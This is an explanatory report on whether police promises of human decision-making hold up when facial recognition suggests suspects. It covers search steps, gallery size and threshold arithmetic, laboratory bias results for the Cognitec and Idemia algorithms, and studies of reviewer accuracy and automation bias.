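# Police promises that a human makes every decision, and whether they hold when facial recognition names the suspect

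## What police promise, and the steps between a face search and an arrest

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police mostly use it to identify a stranger by comparing their picture with stored pictures of known people and looking at the closest results. Sometimes the closest result is the wrong person, and police can end up jailing an innocent person. So police who use the technology, or want to, usually promise that people, not the software, make the decisions.

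On 13 February 2024, Drew Harris, as Commissioner of Ireland's national police force, An Garda Síochána, gave an unusually complete version of this assurance to an Irish parliamentary committee. The committee was examining a draft law that would let gardaí (the force's officers) run facial recognition on recorded footage. Harris said there was "no question of autonomous machine decision-making, ever", and that decisions that can affect a person "are only taken by identifiable and accountable personnel", as RTÉ's *Manual image processing by gardaí 'unfeasible'* reported. The human-decision promise is that software never makes a decision that affects a person, and that an identifiable officer is accountable for each such decision.

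Harris mainly wanted help sorting large volumes of footage, rather than naming suspects. Footage from the Dublin riots of November 2023 ran to more than 22,000 hours, and his chief information officer, Andrew O'Sullivan, told the committee that the plan was "not an identification process" but a way of sifting images. According to the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Justice's *Report on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny* (2024), only one of the Garda's eight planned uses involved identifying people. Harris also said that the force did not intend to run images against a database. The committee pointed out that the draft law would have allowed this and asked for a redraft. The bill that followed in December 2025 leaves database searches to a later law, as McLaughlin (2025) explains in *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*. The promise is easier to keep when the software sorts video than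 when it produces a name, which is the use that worries people. In a submission covered by The Irish Times' *Garda chief to warn of unfeasible digital workload* (2024), Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned the same committee that the technology "does not provide definitive results".

In Britain, where police already use face searches to find names every day, the wording is close to the Irish wording. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) summarises laboratory tests of the matching software that the ministry has chosen for a new national service. It states that "No decisions will be made by the algorithm" and that trained operators "will make their own decisions based on the suggestions from the RFR system" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition). Much of what remains to be found out is whether operators' decisions can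 be their own while also being based on the software's suggestions.

A Home Office guide for the public, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), adds that police "never rely solely on a machine" and that the officer's check makes a wrong arrest far less likely. The second claim needs evidence, but the guide gives test results for the algorithms and no comparable figure for the officers who check their matches.

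The National Police Chiefs' Council coordinates the chief officers of the British forces. In its *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024), the council's lead for AI, Alex Murray, promised that crimes such as violent disorder and domestic abuse will always need a trained officer to "make the final decisions and that will never change". He meant police AI in general, not face searches in particular. *Ireland & Police Use of Facial Recognition*, by an association of super-recognisers (people with an exceptional memory for faces), cites Britain's official Surveillance Camera Code, which asks for human intervention before any decision that affects someone adversely. The association also asks who will verify the software's results in Ireland. That is a fair question, although the association proposes super-recognisers for the job.

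The American promise is more about evidence than about who makes the decision. The New York City Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), requires officers to treat a possible match "as an investigative lead only". A lead may direct their enquiries, but it does not by itself give them probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest. The detective on the case has to find corroborating information first. The department also states that it has never arrested anyone "solely based on facial recognition results", but that statement would still be true if it had arrested someone on a match plus very weak evidence.

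### Three things the promise can mean

These assurances sound alike but commit the police to different things. In rising order of strength, the promise can mean:

1. A named officer takes the last step. The software may have picked out the suspect, but an identifiable person made the arrest and answers for it.
2. That officer judges independently of the software. Shown a wrong candidate, he or she would reject it about as reliably as someone who compared the two faces without knowing that a computer had paired them.
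3. The action rests on evidence that is independent of the match, so that there would be a reason to suspect this person even if the resemblance turned out to be worthless.

Harris's "identifiable and accountable personnel" and Murray's "final decisions" commit the police only to having a named officer responsible for the decision. The Home Office goes further by saying that operators make "their own decisions". New York's corroboration rule is a version of the demand for independent evidence, but how strict it is depends on what detectives there accept as corroboration.

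The steps are ordered by strength, but police can complete a stronger one without a weaker one. For example, a detective might accept a match without looking at it properly and then find the stolen goods in the suspect's flat. But independent judgement alone protects people less than one might expect. The software searches millions of stored faces and returns those most like the picture it was given. If the offender is not among them, the results are all strangers who look like him, and even a careful, unbiased officer can mistake one of them for the man in the picture. A second officer who compares the same two photographs adds another judgement but no new fact about the crime. Corroboration here means evidence that links the person to the offence and does not derive from the match.

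In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to CCTV footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes. According to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), they arrested him at home in Southampton, about 100 miles away, and he said he had never been to Milton Keynes. He was detained for nearly ten hours. The force said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. If so, people looked at the faces and made the decision, and they still got the wrong man. It is also unclear how independent an officer's assessment can be when the officer knows what the software has returned.

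The later sections test the promise in all three senses.

### From the probe to the arrest

The search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. It may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell or social media. In New York, the detective submits it with a case number. A specialist then checks that the policy allows the purpose of the search, chooses which of the submitted pictures to search with, and may ask for better ones. The specialist may crop or rotate the probe image or correct its brightness, but may not alter it in ways that affect the features the software measures.

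The software compares the probe with a gallery, the stored pictures of known people, so it cannot find a culprit whose picture is not there. Most British searches use the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the science office of the UK Parliament. New York's gallery contains arrest and parole photographs, except those from arrests that a court has sealed.

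The software finds the face in the probe, turns its features into a string of numbers (a template), and measures how close that template is to each template in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The chance that two pictures show the same person depends on this score, but also on whether the person in the probe is in the gallery and how many near-doubles the gallery holds. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the pictures show the same person.

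Police set a threshold, a score below which the software reports nothing. With a higher threshold, they get fewer possible matches and fewer wrong ones, but they also miss more of the people they are looking for. A human makes this decision, but long before police have a particular suspect, and it applies to every search.

The search returns a candidate list, which ranks gallery faces by how closely they resemble the probe. A candidate who is not the person in the probe is a false positive. A reviewer then makes the first human judgement about a particular person, comparing the probe with the candidates and deciding whether to pass one on. Britain calls reviewers operators. New York calls them facial recognition investigators, which is easily confused with the investigator, the officer who receives the name and decides what to do about it. New York's reviewers examine each candidate's eyes,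 ears, nose, mouth, chin, hairline, scars and tattoos. They can reject everyone on the list but cannot add anyone to it.

In New York, a chosen candidate then goes to other reviewers for peer review, and a supervisor gives the final approval. This involves at least three people, but the peer reviewers receive a candidate someone has already picked. Blind verification is stricter because the second person does not know the first result or the software's score. The Oireachtas Joint Committee on Justice came closer to this when it recommended periodic sampling by blind peer review and asked that only trained gardaí from outside the investigation do the processing.

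In New York, the detective receives an approved candidate in a report with a printed notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest. In Britain, the operator passes the match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to review it again for accuracy and weigh all the available evidence before any arrest. By the time of the arrest, a single match may have passed through the officer who submitted the probe image, one or more reviewers, a supervisor, the investigator and the arresting officers. In the Choudhury case, a different force, Hampshire, made the arrest. Everyone involved can be identified, but it is harder to say which of them made the decision.

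### Three kinds of search

The steps just described apply to retrospective facial recognition, in which police search with a picture taken earlier. All forces in England and Wales do this. Police have no technical reason to hurry, and the reviewer and the investigator are different people.

With live facial recognition, by contrast, police know whom they want but not where those people are. They draw up a gallery for the occasion, called a watchlist, and point a camera on a van or lamppost at the passing crowd. The software compares every face with the watchlist, and when a score passes the threshold, it sends nearby officers an alert with the two pictures. Those officers do the jobs of both reviewer and investigator, deciding whether the pictures match and whether to approach while the person is walking away.

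British police call the phone-based kind operator-initiated facial recognition. An officer photographs someone who will not or cannot give a name, and an app searches for a match. South Wales and Gwent police use this, and the Metropolitan Police in London is trying it out. Unlike a reviewer at a desk, the officer can compare the stored image with the person's face in real life. But the officer who stopped the person also judges the result, and may well have a suspicion already.

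### How often British police search

Retrospective searches are the everyday use of facial recognition. Police ran 252,798 of them in 2024, by POST's count. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that an inspection of the National Crime Agency and forces in England and Wales found the yearly figure has since passed 300,000 requests. Use varies widely between forces, and several made fewer than a thousand requests in the year to March 2026.

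Even so, most identifications from images may still start with a person. In the year to March 2025, the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and put names to 10,431 of them. Software produced 2,126 of those names, about a fifth, and people produced the rest. The figures come from a freedom of information request by Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's super-recogniser unit. He is not a neutral source, because he thinks the money should go to staff. The figures cover one force in one year, and searches have become more frequent since.

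Live facial recognition scans far more faces and identifies far fewer suspects. Cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces there were using the technology, and a national rollout was planned. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year and recorded 26 arrests, or one for roughly every 15,600 faces. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from its live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025.

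Arrest counts from facial recognition deployments can include arrests that did not come from an alert. Suffolk's force recorded four arrests across three operations in August 2026, but two of those arrests were made during a deployment in which the software produced no alerts. There is also no national total to compare with the number of searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that came from live facial recognition.

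### Automation bias

An officer who is free to reject the software's suggestion may still fail to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking and to discount evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work on how pilots use automated cockpit aids.

The bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion. In a face search, a reviewer makes this error by forwarding a lookalike, and an investigator makes it by treating a sound alibi as a lie because the computer supplied the name. An error of omission is failing to notice what the machine did not flag. The offender may be missing from the candidate list because police never photographed him, or because his score fell just under the threshold, and nobody looks beyond the list. Harris's sifting software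 could lead to errors of omission too. If it misses the ten seconds of video that show a suspect somewhere else, an accountable officer will decide without having seen them.

Agreeing with a tool that is usually right is sensible, and someone who overruled it on every hunch would do worse. Agreement is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, which makes the bias hard to see from outside. Of the 2,077 live alerts that the Metropolitan Police recorded in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct on POST's figures. An officer who approved every alert without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time. The human check is meant to catch the other ten, and nobody can tell from a high rate of agreement whether officers are carrying it out. Testing that requires cases in which the software is wrong and the tester knows it. Psychologists construct such cases in the laboratory. A police force could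 do the same with a seeded test, mixing known wrong candidates in with the real ones and counting how many its reviewers reject.

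## What the software settles before an officer looks

Before a reviewer sees a candidate list, police have decided whose pictures to store, how high to set the similarity threshold and how many candidates to ask for. Those choices cut millions of people down to the few the reviewer judges.

A facial recognition search can only name people whose images are in the gallery. In the Police National Database, these are custody images, which police take when they detain someone at a station, so any suspect the search names has been detained before. Inspectors found that searches could still reach images that police should have deleted, as LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reported.

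Galleries elsewhere cover more people. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) use court papers to reconstruct the search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Michigan's gallery held about 49 million images, including driving licence photographs, so a driver with no police record could turn up as a candidate. Two matching programs each returned 243 candidates. The analyst picked Williams even though his expired licence photograph came ninth on one list and was absent from the other, and his current licence photograph, also in the gallery, was on neither.

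If police had asked for only eight candidates, the analyst would never have seen Williams. But a bad picture can push the real culprit well down the ranking, and a short list could then leave that person out.

### Why a large gallery returns look-alikes

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains where similarity scores come from. Developers train a neural network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its internal numbers so that two pictures of the same person score higher and two of different people score lower. The software can then score faces that were not in the training photographs.

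Software that ranks faces by score always puts someone first, even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. It can return no one only if a threshold is set, and each extra face in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to score above that threshold.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the gallery matters. The numbers are illustrative:

expected false candidates = gallery size × false match rate per comparison

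The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. POST puts the Police National Database's gallery at 16.5 million faces. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, a search of that gallery produces about 16.5 false candidates on average. At 1 in 100 million, the average is 0.165, which means about a 15% chance of at least one false candidate (1 − e^−0.165). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's algorithm puts the gallery at approximately 19 million images, which would raise both averages by about 15%.

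Some faces have many lookalikes in the gallery and others have none, so false candidates cluster in certain searches. The calculation doesn't account for this because it treats all comparisons as independent and equally likely to produce a false match.

How often the top-ranked person is the culprit depends on how often the culprit is in the gallery. Suppose, generously, that the software always ranks him first when he is there, and that he is there for only ten of 100 searches at the stricter rate. Of the other 90 searches, about 15%, or 13.5, return at least one stranger. So 23.5 searches return someone, and the top-ranked person is the culprit in ten of them, or 43%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

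| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | Top candidate is the culprit, at 1 in 100 million | Top candidate is the culprit, at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 87% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% | 10% |

At the looser rate, almost every search returns somebody, so a name at the top of the list adds nothing to what police already knew. The top row of the table applies when a detective is looking for a shoplifter whom local officers have probably arrested before. The bottom row may apply when the shoplifter is a first-time offender, but the candidate list looks much the same.

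### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports measured error rates for the Cognitec algorithm used in the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the work from the laboratory, which is Britain's national measurement institute. Its staff used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets. They added these to a gallery of roughly 180,000 real custody images, chosen to include about 30,000 each of Asian men, Asian women, Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture was not.

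With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but all of those searches were for people who were in the database. The laboratory's other tests varied the threshold. In the table, the false-positive columns show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database returned at least one candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Black | Asian | White |
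|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The much-quoted rates of 5.5% for Black, 4.0% for Asian and 0.04% for white faces therefore apply to a threshold of 0.8. At that setting, the rate also differed by sex, at 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The software also returned more false candidates for people under 42 than for older people.

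The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The standard error for white faces is as large as the figure itself, so a ratio of more than a hundred to one between Black and white faces rests on very few errors in the white group. Lowering the threshold also shrinks the ratio, to about ten to one at 0.75 and four to one at 0.70, but it makes many more people in every group false candidates. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but created a different inequality, because the algorithm then found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones.

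A false positive puts someone in the gallery at risk rather than the person in the probe, who goes unidentified. Most false candidates belong to the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the probe. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly appear first on the lists if the people in the probes had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the wrong candidates in first place, though they account for about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate. White men made up 29% of the wrong candidates and account for 69% of those arrests.

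A rate of 2.7% in the laboratory doesn't mean 2.7% in a police station, because the test gallery differs from the real one in two ways. The test gallery held equal numbers from each group, whereas the real database probably holds far more white men. A white man's picture therefore has many more chances of a false match there than in the test, and the gap between groups may be narrower. The test gallery was also about a hundredth of the size. If every comparison carried the same risk, the laboratory's overall results would imply a false match rate of roughly 1 in 1.3 million at 0.75 and 1 in 100 million at 0.85, close to the two rates in the illustration above. At 0.8, a search of 16.5 million faces would return about 2.5 false candidates on average. These figures are rough extrapolations.

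### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing on National Police Chiefs' Council documents, that the council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The council soon reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase, while Biometric Update, reporting on the later inspection, places both changes in November 2024.

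The council's documents record that the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold. They also record that the change significantly reduced the impact of bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

Wilding and Boffey do not report how many of the vanished matches were correct, so it is unclear how much police lost. The laboratory's results provide a partial check: raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches on its good photographs, whereas police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Either most of the vanished matches were false, or police probe images are so much worse than the laboratory's that many correct matches also score low. Both are probably true to some degree, since the inspection found that the higher setting reduced successful matches as well as false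 positives. A police force could settle the question by following up a sample of the lost candidates.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of test searches where a match existed. In the laboratory's table, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower and rules out 0.85. Police therefore seem to be using a threshold in the range where the laboratory found clear differences between ethnic groups.

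Identifiable people chose the setting, so the episode does not break the promise that software decides nothing. But the officer who later answers for an arrest had no part in that choice and may not know the threshold. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the national data protection regulator, called it disappointing that the ICO had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

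### The replacement algorithm

Part of the problem is that the database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software although version 5.9 is available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, but this is the company's claim about its own product. Instead of upgrading, the Home Office has chosen to switch to an algorithm from Idemia, which it plans to let police use in 2027, Biometric Update reports.

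The laboratory ran the Idemia algorithm on the same photographs, in an evaluation that the Home Office published alongside the Cognitec one. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm found every person who was in the gallery and returned nobody when the person was absent. (Each company uses its own scale, so these thresholds cannot be compared with Cognitec's 0.8.) It made no errors in that range, so error rates did not differ between groups. This is a large improvement, and on this evidence the earlier trade-off between finding suspects and avoiding false matches came largely from the old algorithm.

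Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, the false-positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At 7727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers. The size of these differences therefore depends on which setting police choose and whether they keep to it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests allows police to consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". What happened in 2024 could therefore happen again if forces find that they are getting too few leads.

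A perfect score in this test also leaves some room for error in the real gallery. Zero false positives in about 3,900 searches is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. By the same rough arithmetic as before, that rate would mean that in a gallery of 16.5 million faces, about 7% of searches for people who are not in it would return a false positive. The actual rate may be far lower. But the searches reused the same 401 people, so the test is less informative than the number of searches suggests, and all of the photographs were reasonably good.

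### Poor and edited probe images

The laboratory's photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but police often have to work with a frame from a security camera. Merino and colleagues cite forensic guidance that face recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. They add that blur or very low resolution can increase false positives. The National Physical Laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores of both right and wrong candidates, so police may need different thresholds for different kinds of picture, which a single national threshold does not allow.

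A poor probe also makes it harder for the person checking the software to catch its mistakes. Merino and colleagues asked 100 ordinary people whether pairs of police photographs showed the same man, to set a baseline before testing experts. They chose difficult pairs and shrank one picture in each. With ten pixels between the eyes, participants were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. With five pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time. Their confidence stayed high, at 77% and 70.7%. Training may not help much when the detail is missing. In an earlier experiment that Merino and colleagues describe, the accuracy of 17 forensic experts fell from at least 94% on the best images to between 45% and 54% on the worst.

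Someone therefore has to refuse to search with a bad picture, and that has not always happened. In the Williams case, the analyst searched with a picture whose quality was officially "poor". In another American case, according to the Federation of American Scientists, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian's coverage of the inspection, reports that auditors in Britain found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

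An extra face in an image can make the software search for the wrong person. In some of the laboratory's searches, a small face in the background caused a false recognition. Cognitec's software lets an operator mark the position of the eyes by hand and search again, and the laboratory did this for 28 probes whose first results looked wrong. A person who notices the problem can therefore improve the search before the list appears.

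Editing can also make a probe worse. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science*, a critical review of American police practice, counts manipulated images among the sources of error and warns that software and human mistakes may compound each other. Cropping a picture or turning it upright keeps what the camera recorded, but if an analyst draws in an eye that a hat had covered, the software searches for people with an eye like the drawing. A reviewer who then compares the candidates with the edited picture will find that the eye matches, and may count the match as evidence against a candidate whom the software found because of the drawn eye. New York's ban on altering the features that the software measures guards against this, if analysts follow it.

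### The reply that trained staff catch the errors

The Home Office and the police do not deny that the current algorithm is biased, but they say a trained user and then an investigating officer must visually check every potential match. The Home Office adds that police have reissued their training and guidance so that the bias "does not influence investigations".

For human review to catch the software's mistakes, reviewers would have to be good at rejecting look-alikes, even when every face on the list is wrong. An ordinary ability to tell strangers apart may not be enough for these hard cases. The Federation of American Scientists says the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult comparisons, where a human checker may fail too. The investigating officer would also have to catch errors that the reviewer missed, which is doubtful if the same resemblance misleads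 them both.

Even very good reviewers would not remove the bias if they were equally good with everyone. Suppose they reject nine out of ten false candidates, whatever the person's ethnicity, and each false-positive search returns one candidate. At a threshold of 0.8, when the person searched for is not in the database, the share of searches that give an investigator a wrong name would fall from 5.5% to 0.55% for Black faces and from 0.04% to 0.004% for white faces. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same. To cancel the bias, reviewers would have to reject false matches to Black people much more reliably than false matches to white people.

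The laboratory did not test operators' checks, because they were outside its remit. The record of known harm is also inconclusive. According to Wilding and Boffey, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. Inspectors later could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. In its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS credits police with taking steps against the bias but asks them to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

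Training and supervision may also be weaker than the reply implies. Biometric Update reported that in a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the true share may differ. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. According to figures LBC took from the inspection report, two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none.

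## How reviewers compare faces when the software has already suggested one

The Home Office and the police rely on trained staff to reject the wrong candidates that the software returns. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, and the software makes the job harder in two ways. It finds strangers who closely resemble the person in the probe image, and reviewers know before they compare the two faces that the software scored them as alike. Researchers can study these effects separately by showing people the software's look-alikes without its verdict, or by attaching a verdict to pairs of faces the researchers chose themselves.

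### How often people err without a suggestion

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but they are much worse at matching two pictures of a stranger. In the tests that Merino and colleagues review, accuracy varied a lot with the pictures used. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people judged 89.9% of pairs correctly, but both pictures of the same person came from a single photo session. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style portrait with a student-card photograph, taken on average almost nine months apart. Sixty untrained people judged 66% of those pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

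A police reviewer usually compares one face with a whole list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used Cognitec software to search more than a million Australian ones and kept the eight closest faces for each probe photo. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older picture of the person in the probe. Participants had to pick out the person in the probe or say that nobody on the list matched.

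In the first experiment, 36 students checked each list with no time limit. They were right on 45.1% of lists when the person in the probe photo was in their forties, and on 39.0% when the person was a child. In the second experiment, everyone had 18 seconds per list. The 48 untrained participants were right on 47.6% of lists, and the 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work were right on 48.1%. Seven specialist facial examiners, who investigate suspected passport fraud, were right on 69.1%.

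Since half of the lists did not contain the right person, someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport officers, but would never have identified anyone. In an American government test, the software put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. White and colleagues estimate that reviewers like these would reduce the whole system's accuracy to about half of what such tests suggest.

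The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day on average, but those with more years in the job did no better. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had earlier found officers no better than students. When the officers compared people standing in front of them with photo cards, they accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else.

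The facial examiners missed the right person about as often as everyone else, but they chose the wrong person less often, which is the mistake that puts innocent people at risk. There were only seven examiners, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. It is also unclear whether training made them better or whether people who are good with faces tend to become examiners and stay in the job.

### Seeing worse and saying yes more readily

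Reviewers may accept more wrong candidates because they have become worse at telling faces apart or more willing to call two faces a match. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of similarity, usually stronger when the pictures show the same person. The reviewer says "same" when that impression passes an internal cut-off.

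The theory needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer accepts. From these, researchers calculate:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.2 becomes −0.84. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means the reviewer tells them apart better. The criterion is 0 for a reviewer who favors neither answer, positive for one who is reluctant to say "same" and negative for one who says it readily.

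Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of same-person pairs and 20% of different-person pairs as matches. The reviewer's sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, is 1.68, and the criterion (c), which measures bias toward answering yes or no, is 0. If each pair is then labeled "same person" and the rates rise to 88% and 30%, sensitivity hardly changes, at 1.70, but the criterion falls to about −0.33, meaning the reviewer has become more willing to say yes.

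If half the pairs showed the same person, the label would lower overall accuracy only from 80% to 79%, so someone who looked only at accuracy could miss its effect. The harm depends on how many candidates are wrong. If only ten of every 100 candidates were the right person, the reviewer would forward eight right and 18 wrong candidates without the label, and about nine right and 27 wrong with it.

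### Look-alikes chosen by the software

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people reject the software's look-alikes when they do not see its verdict. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on 2,290 good-quality portraits. For each algorithm, they defined three bands of strictness. The loosest band contained pairs of strangers that would pass a threshold set to accept 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different people but fail a threshold set to accept 1 in 10,000. For the strictest band, the two thresholds were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs that met their selection rules.

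The 801 volunteers had no training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain the people were different to certain they were the same, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The middle false-alarm rate in the table is back-calculated from d′ and c.

| False match rate of the software | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
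|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Untrained volunteers caught about 91% of the software's mistakes in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest, so human review does remove errors. But the share of mistakes they missed more than doubled, from about 9% to 21%. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection "dropped by more than half", which their own figures contradict. The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person.

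The criterion (c) probably fell because of how it is calculated, although Edakoth and colleagues read the fall as a sign that the volunteers became less cautious with the harder pairs. The volunteers saw all the pairs in random order, and the hit rate (H) in every row comes from the same matching pairs. If H stays fixed and the false alarm rate (F) rises, c has to fall by half as much as sensitivity (d′), and it did. The simpler explanation is that the strangers in the harder pairs looked more alike.

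A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer innocent people under suspicion, even though reviewers wrongly accept a larger share of the false matches it produces. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and at the volunteers' error rates about 90 would get past review. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 produces ten, and about two would get past.

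Searches of the national database may produce harder cases than any in the experiment. The rough extrapolation in the previous section puts even a threshold of 0.75 on the current British algorithm just beyond the strictest band. Edakoth and colleagues did not have enough portraits to test pairs that rare, but they expect people to do even worse on them. Police probe images are also usually poorer. However, trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers.

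The four algorithms also differed in how hard their mistakes were to spot. In the strictest band, d′ was 1.44 for one algorithm and 1.06 for another, which means volunteers wrongly accepted about 17% of the first algorithm's pairs and 29% of the second's. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should test both how often an algorithm makes errors and how well people catch them. The advice is sensible, but the ranking of these algorithms is less certain, since each supplied only three wrong pairs per band and one pair of near-doubles could account for much of the difference.

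Adensamer and Klausner (2021) note in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* that fingerprint databases, like face galleries, return closer look-alikes as they grow. White and colleagues found a possible sign of this in their passport lists. Participants were right more often when the person in the probe was not white (52.3% against 48.1%), mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. The researchers suggest that the software had more white faces to choose from, so it found closer look-alikes for white people. If reviewers reject wrong candidates from smaller groups more easily, they may slightly offset the software's bias against those groups. But the researchers did not set out to test this, and a gap of four percentage points is far too small to offset the differences in the British laboratory results.

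### When the software's verdict is on the screen

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) tested whether people can ignore a computer's answer. They showed 30 students 210 pairs of faces, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". As at a passport gate, most pairs were genuine matches, and only 15 showed different people. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. Fysh and Bindemann warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels.

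The students could not fully ignore the labels. On same-person pairs, they were right 81% of the time with a correct label, 76% with an unresolved one and 72% with a wrong one. On different-person pairs, the figures were 69%, 63% and 61%. The 61% is a rough figure because each student saw only three different-person pairs labelled "same", but labels had about the same effect on both kinds of pair.

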